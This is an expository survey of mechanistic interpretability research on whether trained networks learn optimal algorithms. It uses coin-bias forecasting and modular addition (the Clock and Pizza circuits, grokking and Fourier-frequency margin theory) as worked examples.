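# When trained networks discover optimal algorithms and when they settle for adequate ones

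## What counts as an optimal algorithm for a network

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many numbers, called weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the weights until the network does well on examples of a task. For most tasks, such as continuing a piece of English text, nobody can write down the best possible method, so researchers can't compare the network's method with it. For a few tasks, such as adding hours on a clock face, sorting a list or fitting a line to noisy points, computer scientists know a good method, and for some of these they can prove that no other method does better. Researchers therefore train networks on such tasks and work out how the networks get their answers. A network may use the known method, another that is just as good, or a shortcut that works only on inputs like those in training.

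In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked, "Under what conditions do neural network models discover familiar algorithmic solutions to algorithmic tasks?" Earlier researchers had taken apart a small network trained on clock-face addition and found that it added angles, much as a person reading a clock does. Zhong and colleagues trained slightly different networks on the same problem and found a second, previously undescribed method that was equally accurate. Whether either method is optimal depends on what "optimal" means, and for a network it can mean at least four things.

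### How a network computes, and how training changes it

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by weights, adds the products and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) and keeps a running list of numbers for each position in the sequence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write a standard layer as two additions to that list, h:

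h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query at each position and compares it with a key at every position it can read from. The closer the match, the more information the head copies across. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the list by one set of weights, applies a nonlinear rule and multiplies the result by a second set. Because attention and the MLP only add to the running list, a researcher can measure what each contributes, or ablate (remove) one and see whether the output changes.

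The network outputs a score, called a logit, for each candidate answer, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. The margin is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any wrong answer.

Training starts from random weights, which are set by a random number called the seed. A loss function scores the network's predictions. The usual one, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on a batch of examples, moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights a little at each step. This favors the solution that needs less total weight when two solutions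 give equally good answers.

The loss depends only on a network's outputs, not on the algorithm that produces them. This is why Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, writes that training "selects for behavior, not circuitry". Weight decay is a partial exception because it acts directly on the weights, and it can affect which algorithm the network learns.

### Functions and algorithms

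A function pairs each valid input with an output. An algorithm is a series of steps that computes the output from the input, and there are usually many algorithms for the same function.

There are at least two ways to check whether a list of ten numbers, each between 1 and 10, contains every number exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, 3 and so on. Another only checks for duplicates, because ten numbers with ten possible values and no repeats must include every value. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six transformers by hand, four that sort and two that check for duplicates, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 variants got at least 96% of cases right. On a measure of how closely their internal activity matched, different sorting versions averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting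 and duplicate-checking versions averaged 0.01. The experiment shows that the two algorithms can produce nearly the same behavior and that examining a network's internal activity can distinguish them. Because Sun and Toneva chose each network's algorithm in advance and constrained the variants to keep it, the experiment doesn't show which one a network would learn if training rewarded only right answers.

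Trained networks also vary, though their variation is harder to interpret. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest group of internal units that could carry the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may have learned 30 different algorithms or, more plausibly, something close to one algorithm spread over a varying number of units.

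Neither different weights nor matching outputs show whether two networks use the same algorithm. Schiffman trained three transformers, from different seeds, to predict a sequence in which each symbol depends, with fixed probabilities, on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but in each network a small, three-dimensional part of the activity accounted for all of its performance on the task, and the contents of these parts matched across networks with correlations near 0.99.

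The distinction matters because we usually can't test a network on every input. Two networks that agree on every training input may give different outputs on a new one. Their learned algorithms, the computations that their trained weights carry out, determine how they differ.

### Exactness

An exact algorithm is right on every legal input. Most people have this standard in mind, and it is stricter than high accuracy. Suppose a network for the ten-number task only checked whether the numbers add up to 55. Every correct list would pass, and the check would be wrong on only about 4 in 100 random lists. But it would also pass the incorrect list 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, which adds up to 55 too. The check is a heuristic, which means it is right on common inputs but wrong on some legal ones.

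A lookup table can solve a finite problem exactly, so exactness doesn't require a clever algorithm. Addition modulo 59, for example, has only 3,481 possible questions, and a table with 3,481 entries answers them all. No table is long enough for addition of whole numbers of any length, and no finite test can establish that a network gets every case right, so showing that it does requires a proof. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width can learn binary addition and multiplication exactly from a modest number of examples. These examples are templates for the single steps of the procedure, rather than ordinary sums with their answers. A network trained this way learns to execute an algorithm that somebody else supplied, which is much easier than finding one.

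### Bayes optimality: a coin of unknown bias

Many tasks have no right answer. One example is forecasting the probability of heads on a coin's next toss when its bias is unknown and it has come up heads 3 times in 4 tosses.

The raw frequency is 3/4. But suppose that, before the first toss, every bias θ between 0 and 1 was equally likely. The chance of the observed sequence is θ³(1−θ), and the best forecast is the average of θ with each value weighted by that chance:

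∫θ⁴(1−θ)dθ ÷ ∫θ³(1−θ)dθ = (1/30) ÷ (1/20) = 4/6

Laplace's general rule gives the probability of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), as though the forecaster had already seen one extra head and one extra tail. After three heads in four tosses, the expected log loss on the next toss is only about 0.025 bits higher for a forecast of 3/4, the raw frequency, than for Laplace's 4/6. The raw frequency does far worse after a single toss, because after one head it forecasts heads with certainty, and the loss is infinite if the next toss is a tail.

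A forecast is optimal only relative to a prior, an assumption about how likely each bias is. The forecast of 4/6 assumes that all biases are equally likely. *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin* (2012) describes a family of priors for which the best forecast is (heads + β)/(tosses + 2β). Laplace's rule is the case β = 1. With β = 10, which suits a world where most coins are nearly fair, the best forecast for the same four tosses drops to 13/24, or 0.54. If the world holds only two kinds of coin, equally common, with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, the tosses favor the second kind by 16 to 1, and the best forecast is 13/17, or about 0.76, slightly above the raw frequency of 0.75.

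The Bayes-optimal predictor has the lowest possible average error for the distribution that tasks and data come from. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain why training should lead a network to this predictor. Suppose each training step draws a new coin at random, generates tosses from it, and takes a gradient step on the log loss. The average excess loss of the network π over the Bayes-optimal predictor ξ is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ξ‖π), which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero only when they agree. The loss is therefore lowest when the network predicts as ξ does, but it's possible that no setting of the weights can express ξ, or that training doesn't find one that does.

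For coins, both conditions seem to hold. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one two-layer transformer on coins of every bias and another on the two-coin world. Each followed the Bayes-optimal forecast for its own prior. On fresh sequences from the two-coin world, the total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the network trained on that world than for the other. The gap between the two Bayes-optimal predictors was 2.290 bits.

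Even a match this close doesn't show which algorithm the network uses, because Bayes optimality, like exactness, is a property of the function it computes. A network could get 4/6 by doing the integral, by counting heads and applying Laplace's rule, or by counting heads and looking up the answer. A Bayes-optimal predictor can also give absurd answers on inputs that never occur in training, because those inputs contribute nothing to the average loss.

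Exactness and Bayes optimality coincide when the input fully determines the answer. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), which studies networks that predict how patterns on a grid evolve, notes that with random rules even the Bayes-optimal predictor must err on some fraction of cases. The optimal algorithm also depends on the scoring rule. If one outcome has probability 0.9 and the other 0.1, a network minimizes its expected log loss by reporting exactly those probabilities. It maximizes accuracy by always naming the likelier outcome, which is right 90% of the time, while guessing at random with the same odds is right 82% of the time.

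### Cost and the training objective

A third criterion is efficiency, which means using the fewest steps, layers or units that will do the job. Efficiency depends on the algorithm and its implementation, so comparing outputs cannot measure it. *Neural Sculpting* (2023) reports that networks trained on functions built from simple gates often settled on a layout with two to six more connections than the function required. Measures of efficiency also conflict. An ordinary computer can loop over a long list for as long as it needs to, while a transformer with ten layers gets ten rounds of attention in one pass, whatever the length of the list, but handles all positions at once. In linear regression, the best estimate from noisy data is also distinct from the best numerical procedure for computing that estimate.

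The fourth yardstick is the training objective, meaning the loss plus any penalties. It is the only one that gradient descent acts on, and it can favor an algorithm that does more computation than the task needs. Schiffman trained networks to add on a 53-hour clock, which a network can do by rotating a point around a circle at any one of 26 frequencies. Under prolonged training with weight decay, the networks came to use nearly all 26. When he switched weight decay off after the networks had mastered the task, they continued to use only a few.

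A penalty on weight size favors spreading the computation over many frequencies, because the penalty grows with the *square* of each weight. Suppose correct answers need a total margin of 1 and the frequencies are equally useful. One frequency at strength 1 incurs a penalty of 1, two at strength ½ incur ¼ + ¼ = ½, and 26 at strength 1/26 incur only 1/26. Using 26 frequencies would seem wasteful to an engineer who counts parts, but it is close to optimal under the training objective.

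Calling an algorithm "merely adequate" therefore requires naming a measure. An algorithm is merely adequate by that measure when it falls short of the best but does well enough that training doesn't replace it. The 26-frequency network is merely adequate in its number of parts. The add-to-55 check would be merely adequate in exactness, which is far more worrying because its failures would stay hidden until it was given a list it gets wrong.

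### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have several ways to find out which algorithm a network has learned, and they support different conclusions.

| Evidence | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | Trace the computation through one network and disable parts of it | The steps that this network carries out |
| Matching outputs | Compare its predictions with those of a known algorithm | The same function on the inputs tried, by whatever steps |
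| Stress tests | Try inputs unlike those in training | Where the learned rule breaks, and so which candidates to rule out |
| Varied training data | Retrain on other mixtures of tasks | Which features of the data lead to which solution |
| Repeated runs | Change the seed and little else | How reliably training reaches a given solution |
| Proofs about training | Derive the outcome under simplifying assumptions | What must happen wherever the assumptions hold |
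| Larger models | Examine networks that nobody built for the experiment | Whether similar computations occur outside toy tasks |

Comparing networks by their outputs is easy but misses a lot. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that it misses any mechanism that acts only on inputs outside the test set. A stronger result, proved by He and colleagues, is that any network with internal loops has a loop-free twin with the same outputs at a chosen delay, so no number of input–output trials at that delay can tell the two apart. In their worked example, recording from one interior unit distinguished them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

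Examining a network's internals does not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to report whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. The network was small enough for them to check every possible location for a candidate algorithm. The standard test is to alter an intermediate value inside the network and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Two incompatible algorithms passed this test perfectly, and each fit in several different places. A claim to have found *the* algorithm is therefore only as strong as the alternatives that have been ruled out. Clock-face addition is a favorable case, because the two methods that Zhong and colleagues compared predict visibly different patterns in the logits.

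## Evidence from reading weights: modular addition

Modular addition, written (a + b) mod p, takes two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by p. The textbook method is to add the numbers and subtract p if the result is p or more. On a 12-hour clock, where p is 12, 8 + 6 is 14, and 14 − 12 is 2.

The networks in this literature can't begin this way because they receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, not as a quantity. Nothing in the input shows that 8 is more than 6 or comes after 7. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, point out that a network can't tell addition from multiplication. The table for multiplying the numbers 1 to 12 modulo 13 is identical to the table for adding modulo 12 once the symbols are renamed. The network has to infer from examples how the symbols are related. When researchers read the weights of trained networks,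 they found the symbols arranged on circles.

### Adding on circles

A table of weights called the embedding gives each symbol its starting list of numbers. In a trained network, some combinations of these numbers act as coordinates on a circle. At frequency k, the symbol a sits at the angle 2πka/p, so its coordinates are cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p). For p = 12, frequency 1 puts consecutive numbers 30° apart, as on an ordinary clock, and frequency 5 puts them 150° apart. The network combines the angles of a and b, and its logit for each candidate answer c is roughly

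Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the frequencies k that the network uses.

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. For 8 + 6 at frequency 1, the angles 240° and 180° add up to 420°. That is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. Candidate 2 therefore scores 1, but its neighbors 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is uncomfortably close. Adding frequencies 3 and 5 fixes this:

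| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 or 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 or 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 or 10 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 or 9 | −0.87 | 0 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |

Each frequency alone gives some wrong answers a high score. These wrong answers differ from one frequency to the next, so the errors cancel when the scores are added, and the correct answer's margin grows.

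### Grokking and the first full reading

Power and colleagues trained a small transformer on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level. They called this delayed jump "grokking". When they plotted the output weights of networks trained on modular addition, the points representing the numbers sometimes formed a circle.

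Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, then worked out the whole computation in one such network. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions for p = 113. Of the 56 available frequencies, the trained network relied on five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If x and y are the angles of a and b at one frequency, its attention and MLP layers compute

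cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

and its output weights compare the resulting angle with the angle of each candidate.

The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. To check whether the other 5% mattered, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's. The loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies left the network doing no better than guessing, and removing all the others slightly improved its performance. These tests are better evidence than the fit because the proposed algorithm could easily have failed them.

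Knowing the finished algorithm also let them study how it formed. They measured the loss of earlier versions of the network with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. Both measures changed smoothly well before accuracy on unseen questions jumped at around 10,000 passes through the data. They divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The jump came during cleanup, when weight decay removes what remains of the memorized answers. As Barez and colleagues note, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. These measures therefore couldn't have been used to forecast which algorithm the network would learn.

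Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. But Power and colleagues saw grokking in a million-step run without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation.

### Clock and Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found a method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock, that multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b. Zhong and colleagues discovered another method, the Pizza, that averages the two points instead.

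On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2, and the midpoint between 8 (at 240°) and 6 (at 180°) lies in the direction 210°. The sum 1 + 1 also equals 2, and its midpoint lies at 30°, directly across the center. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 2 fall on the line through these two points. Each answer has its own line, and together the lines cut the disc into slices. To read off the answer, the network must ignore which side of the center the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy for an MLP to compute. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, a few absolute values are enough to approximately double the angle. Doubling 210° gives 420°, or 60°, the position of 2.

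Unlike the Clock, the Pizza fails when two numbers sit opposite each other, because their midpoint is the center of the disc whatever their sum. The pairs 8 and 2, 7 and 1, and 9 and 3 all share this midpoint, although their sums differ. In general, the Pizza's logit at each frequency is the Clock's logit multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite positions. Networks compensate by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle usually isn't on another.

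Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the methods apart. They trained two versions of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always weights the two inputs equally.

The first measure compares how the logits respond to small changes in the embeddings of a and of b. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two embeddings, so the responses should match. Their similarity was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one. The second measure runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b. The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. When all but one circle was deleted from the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to 33%, and it got every question wrong at certain differences between a and b,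 as the Pizza formula predicts.

They then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Weak attention led to Pizzas and strong attention to Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to produce a Clock. They attribute this to attention being able to supply the multiplication that the Clock needs, while extra width mostly benefits the other layers, which can compute absolute values. At width 1,024, after several tries, they got a Pizza even with full attention.

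The switch came with a change in how easily the architecture could carry out the operation each method needs. Accuracy can't explain the switch, because both methods reach perfect accuracy.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

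The ordinary theorem breaks a remainder problem into smaller ones. For example, 14 mod 12 can be found using 12 = 4 × 3. The remainder of 14 on division by 4 is 2, which leaves the candidates {2, 6, 10}. Its remainder on division by 3 is also 2, which leaves {2, 5, 8, 11}. Only 2 is in both sets, so it is the answer. Such sets of equally spaced numbers are called cosets, and a circle can be used to pick them out. At frequency 3 on the 12-hour clock, 2, 6 and 10 land on the same point, so all three score 1 in the k = 3 column of the table above.

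Frequency 5 has no factor in common with 12, so it puts each number at a different point on the circle. The nearest neighbors of 2 on that circle are 7 and 9, each 30° away. McCracken and colleagues call a set like {9, 2, 7} an *approximate coset*. Its members are close together on the circle, so a neuron with that frequency responds to them similarly. The approximate coset around 2 at frequency 1 is {1, 2, 3}, and again 2 is the only number in both sets. This version works even when p is prime and there are no useful exact cosets.

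They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using both kinds of attention and many training settings. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input was close to the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b of the same frequency. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, most networks kept perfect accuracy, although the deeper layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. For p = 66, which has exact cosets, every architecture favored the frequencies that produce them.

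I'd be cautious about how much the new description adds, given how it came about.

 

McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to learn the exact theorem whenever p had factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, alongside others with none, and the neurons looked alike either way, so the team loosened the definition of a coset to allow approximate ones. In their proof, they acknowledge that any neuron with a wave-shaped response satisfies the looser definition. Saying that neurons respond to approximate cosets is therefore close to saying that they respond in waves, which was already part of both the Clock and the Pizza accounts. But the theory also predicts that the number of frequencies should grow with the logarithm of p, and it did in their networks.

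They compare the two circuits to two programs that explore a network of links by breadth-first search but store their data differently. This comparison understates the difference, because whether a network multiplies or averages affects which questions it gets wrong when a circle is missing. If an algorithm is a series of steps, multiplying and averaging are different algorithms in the same family, even though they share an abstract description.

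Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that trained networks do not in fact take different steps. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on p = 59 and examined the first-layer neurons that share a frequency as a group. If each neuron's wave in a lines up with its wave in b, the group's activity forms a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the two waves are unrelated, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

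Networks with constant or ordinary attention produced discs, as did a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. Only a design that kept the two embeddings side by side instead of mixing them produced a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

This is a stronger argument for unity than the abstract description because it concerns what the networks compute. But it covers mainly the input to the first layer of neurons, and some differences remain later in the network. The two kinds of attention still gave clearly different results on the measure that compares responses to a and b, and the networks with ordinary attention were spread over a wide range. Some of their neurons also carried a wave in a + b, which attention must have supplied by multiplying. The evidence fits a continuum better than two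 separate algorithms or a single one: most networks start from something like a Pizza, and those with ordinary attention add varying amounts of multiplication.

### How the neurons combine, and where the frequencies come from

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), He, Wang and colleagues, a different team from the one that trained the parity networks, explain how a precise answer can come from many imprecise neurons. They trained a two-layer network with 512 neurons on addition modulo p = 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency k. Its incoming weights followed the wave cos(2πka/p + φ), where the phase φ sets the position of the peaks, and its outgoing weights followed cos(2πkc/p + ψ). In every neuron, ψ was almost exactly twice φ.

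To keep the algebra simple, suppose each neuron squares its input. Its contribution to the logit of c is then proportional to

cos²(πk(a − b)/p) × [cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) + 2 cos(2πkc/p + 2φ) + cos(2πk(a + b + c)/p + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets is independent of φ, and it peaks at the right answer. The other two are noise. The network's phases were spread evenly around the circle, so the noise cancels when the neurons' contributions are added up.

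Even in the ideal case, with every frequency present, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves false peaks at 2a and 2b, half as high as the true one. For 8 + 6 mod 23, the true peak is at 14 and the false ones are at 16 and 12. They come from the factor in front of the brackets, which also causes the Pizza algorithm's problem with opposite pairs. The right answer still has the highest probability, and larger weights can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired.

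The real network used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. He and colleagues tested whether the squared version is a fair substitute by swapping the rule after training, without adjusting any weights. With squares, fourth powers or absolute values, the network still got every answer right. With cubes, or with no nonlinear rule at all, accuracy fell to about 4%, the rate expected from guessing among 23 answers. The algorithm therefore depends only on the part of the rule that treats positive and negative inputs alike. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) supports this with a proof that ReLU neurons with random phases and matching output phases give the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the network widens.

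He and colleagues also explain why each neuron ends up with one frequency. At the start, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. While the weights are small, each frequency grows independently, at a rate that depends on its current size and on how close ψ is to 2φ. A frequency grows faster as it gets larger, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. For the squared version with equal starting sizes, they proved that the frequency with the best-aligned phases almost always wins. The random seed therefore determines which frequency each neuron gets, but not the kind of solution the neurons form together.

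The same forces produce grokking when the network sees only part of the table. He and colleagues trained on 75% of the questions, with weight decay, and found three stages:

1. The network memorizes the training questions. It also gets about 70% of the test questions right, but only because a + b and b + a look the same to it. It fails on every pair that it has seen in neither order.
2. The loss continues to strengthen each neuron's leading frequency while weight decay trims the others, and the test loss drops sharply.
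3. From about step 10,000, the loss is so small that weight decay does nearly all the work, slowly clearing up the last errors.

Nanda and colleagues describe a general mechanism that grows alongside memorized answers, and Barez and colleagues summarize a theory in which a memorizing circuit and a general one compete on efficiency. In the network that He and colleagues studied, however, the memorizing solution was already a noisy version of the circular one, and training removed the noise instead of replacing the solution.

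### What depends on the analyst

A Fourier transform can rewrite any weights as a sum of waves, even random ones, so finding waves in a network isn't evidence of how it works. It is more informative that a few waves are enough. Five of 56 frequencies were enough to describe one network, and a single frequency was enough for each neuron in another. A good fit can also mislead. When Zhong and colleagues isolated circles in their Pizza network, the Clock formula still explained 75% of the variance in its logits. That looked poor only in comparison with the Pizza formula, which explained 99%, and the comparison wasn't possible until someone had thought of the Pizza formula.

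How analysts describe a neuron also depends on where they measure it. Nanda and colleagues measured the neurons' output and described it in terms of products of waves, while McCracken and colleagues measured the input and described it as a sum of waves. Both descriptions can be right, because ReLU turns a sum of waves into a pattern that contains products.

Researchers also tend to look for a pattern once it is known. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a neuron in a transformer trained on a more complicated arithmetic task matches the expected wave almost perfectly. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the expected products in a model that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. Both results suggest that the circular solution isn't limited to one kind of network, but a match in one neuron can't rule out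 other mechanisms elsewhere.

Which networks researchers choose to read may matter most. Zhong and colleagues compared Clocks and Pizzas only in networks whose embeddings formed nearly perfect circles. Only 34% of their accurate one-layer transformers passed this test, as did only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the algorithms of these networks were left for later work. McCracken and colleagues used the same transformer design but looked for waves in the neurons instead of circles in the embeddings, and they found few exceptions in one-layer networks. Many of the networks that failed the circle test may therefore also have been using waves.

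## How close the modular addition solution comes to the best possible

The circle-based solution can answer every question correctly, so no algorithm is more accurate. Size and the training objective are more demanding measures, and no network is best on both, because the smallest network for modular addition has a handful of neurons while the training objective favors one with hundreds.

### One frequency is enough to be right

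With a single frequency, the sum of cosines that gives each logit has only one term. When p is prime, that term is largest at the right answer whatever the frequency, so one circle is enough to answer every question. The trouble is the margin. Some wrong answer always sits right next to the correct one on the circle, and for p = 59 its logit is lower by only

1 − cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.006.

With logits of this size, the network would give the right answer a probability of about 3.6% and each neighboring answer almost the same. It would get every question right, but its log loss would be 3.3, compared with 4.1 for random guessing. It could reduce this loss by scaling up its weights, but a margin of 1 would require logits 176 times as large, and weight decay penalizes large weights.

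If the network uses all 29 frequencies instead, every term is 1 at the right answer, so the logit is 29. At every wrong answer, the terms sum to exactly −½. The margin is therefore 29.5. That is about 1.02 per frequency, roughly 180 times the margin from one frequency alone.

### Few neurons, large weights

A network doesn't need circles at all. Its first layer of weights could assign the value 0 to the symbol for 0, 1 to the symbol for 1 and so on. Three ReLU neurons could then carry out the textbook method:

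s = ReLU(a + b) − p × [ReLU(a + b − p + 1) − ReLU(a + b − p)]

The bracket is 0 when a + b is less than p, and 1 otherwise. For 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock, this gives 14 − 12 × (3 − 2) = 2. If the output layer gives each candidate c the logit 2cs − c², the right answer's logit is at least 1 higher than any other. This network is exact and tiny, but for p = 59 its largest weight is 2 × 58 × 59 = 6,844. The training objective heavily penalizes weights that large.

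The choice of activation function also affects how many neurons a network needs. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, replaced ReLU with a sine wave and proved that two neurons can then add any number of terms exactly. One neuron can compute the sine of the total angle and the other its cosine. ReLU networks without biases need at least (m − p)/(p + 2) neurons to add m terms modulo p. In experiments, the sine networks stayed nearly perfect on sums much longer than those in training, while the ReLU networks fell to chance. Part of the usual learned solution's size therefore comes from building waves out of ReLU's straight pieces.

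### Why the largest margin takes every frequency

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) worked out which network the training objective favors. They considered networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. Each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² × w_c to the logit of c, where u, v and w are its weights for the first number a, the second number b and the answer c. They asked which network has the largest margin on its worst question for a fixed total weight. An earlier theorem shows that as the penalty on weights shrinks toward zero, the networks with the lowest penalized training loss approach the largest possible margin.

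They measure total weight in a slightly unusual way, by cubing the size of each neuron's weights, adding up the cubes and taking the cube root. Doubling a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so a network can split one neuron into several smaller copies without increasing this total.

With at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons, the largest margin for a total weight of 1 is

√(2/27) ÷ [√p × (p − 1)].

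In every network that reaches the best possible solution, each neuron uses a single frequency, and together the neurons use every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

Neurons specialize in one frequency because their weights multiply. Averaged over all questions and wrong answers, a neuron's margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, where each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in u, v and w. If a neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it splits its squared weight equally between two frequencies, each has strength 0.71, and the sum falls to 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71.

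This average doesn't depend on how the neurons divide up the frequencies. But the actual margin depends on the highest-scoring wrong answer, so it equals the average only when all the wrong answers tie. For them to tie, the logits must contain every frequency equally, as in the 29-frequency sum above. If a frequency is missing, some wrong answers score higher than others.

The formula also shows that, for p = 59, 232 neurons contributing equally can reach a margin of 1 with no weight above about 0.2. The three-neuron network needs weights in the thousands to reach the same margin, although the comparison is rough because its neurons use ReLU.

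When trained, networks of the kind the theorem covers approached the predicted margin, and nearly all of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. In ReLU networks with ordinary weight decay, about 90% of each neuron's strength was in one frequency. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the result to sums of several numbers. A network with 2,944 neurons, trained to add four numbers modulo 47, used all 23 frequencies.

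How close a network comes to the optimum depends on its training and architecture. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, shows that a single ReLU neuron trained on the full table without weight decay need not settle on one frequency. Sharing weights between the two inputs also reduces the margin somewhat. The network that He and colleagues analyzed shares them, so even its ideal version has false peaks at 2a and 2b. These score higher than the other wrong answers, so the wrong answers can't all tie.

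### How many frequencies networks learn

Many networks use far fewer frequencies than the maximum-margin result calls for. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues took apart used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues offer a reason why a small number is good enough. Suppose a network adds up m frequencies chosen at random, and write n for the modulus. Their theorem states that, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's logit exceeds every other by more than δm if

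m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] ÷ [ln(π/δ) − 1].

If n = 113 and ρ and δ are both 0.5, then 2 − 2ρ is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the condition becomes m > 9.455 ÷ 0.838 = 11.28. So 12 random frequencies have at least an even chance of giving a margin above 6. The formula seems to give somewhat too low a number for very large moduli. For n = 1,000,000 it gives 33 frequencies, while a direct estimate of the odds gives a little over 40. The required number grows with the logarithm of n under either estimate. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a trained network that uses five frequencies doesn't contradict it.

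The number of frequencies a network learns depends heavily on its architecture. When each number switches on its own input unit, McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer learn all n/2 or so frequencies, as the maximum-margin theorem predicts. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer cuts this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. The reduction would explain why earlier researchers, whose transformers had trainable embeddings, usually found three to seven frequencies. Solutions with a single frequency occur only rarely and at extreme training settings.

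Training time may be part of the answer. The transformers that Schiffman trained on a 53-hour clock only gradually came to use nearly all 26 frequencies. He tracked the "algorithmic core", a small part of the network's activity that can do the task on its own and without which accuracy falls to about chance. The core formed when the networks began to generalize, after about 800 passes through the data, and had around 15 dimensions. With weight decay, it grew to about 50 dimensions by 20,000 passes, two for each frequency.

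The network became more redundant. About the same number of dimensions was *sufficient* for the task, but Schiffman had to remove many more before accuracy fell to chance. He explains this by noting that spreading a margin over more frequencies takes less total weight, but his explanation covers only the nearest wrong answer. The theorem of Morwani and colleagues covers all wrong answers, and it also favors using every frequency.

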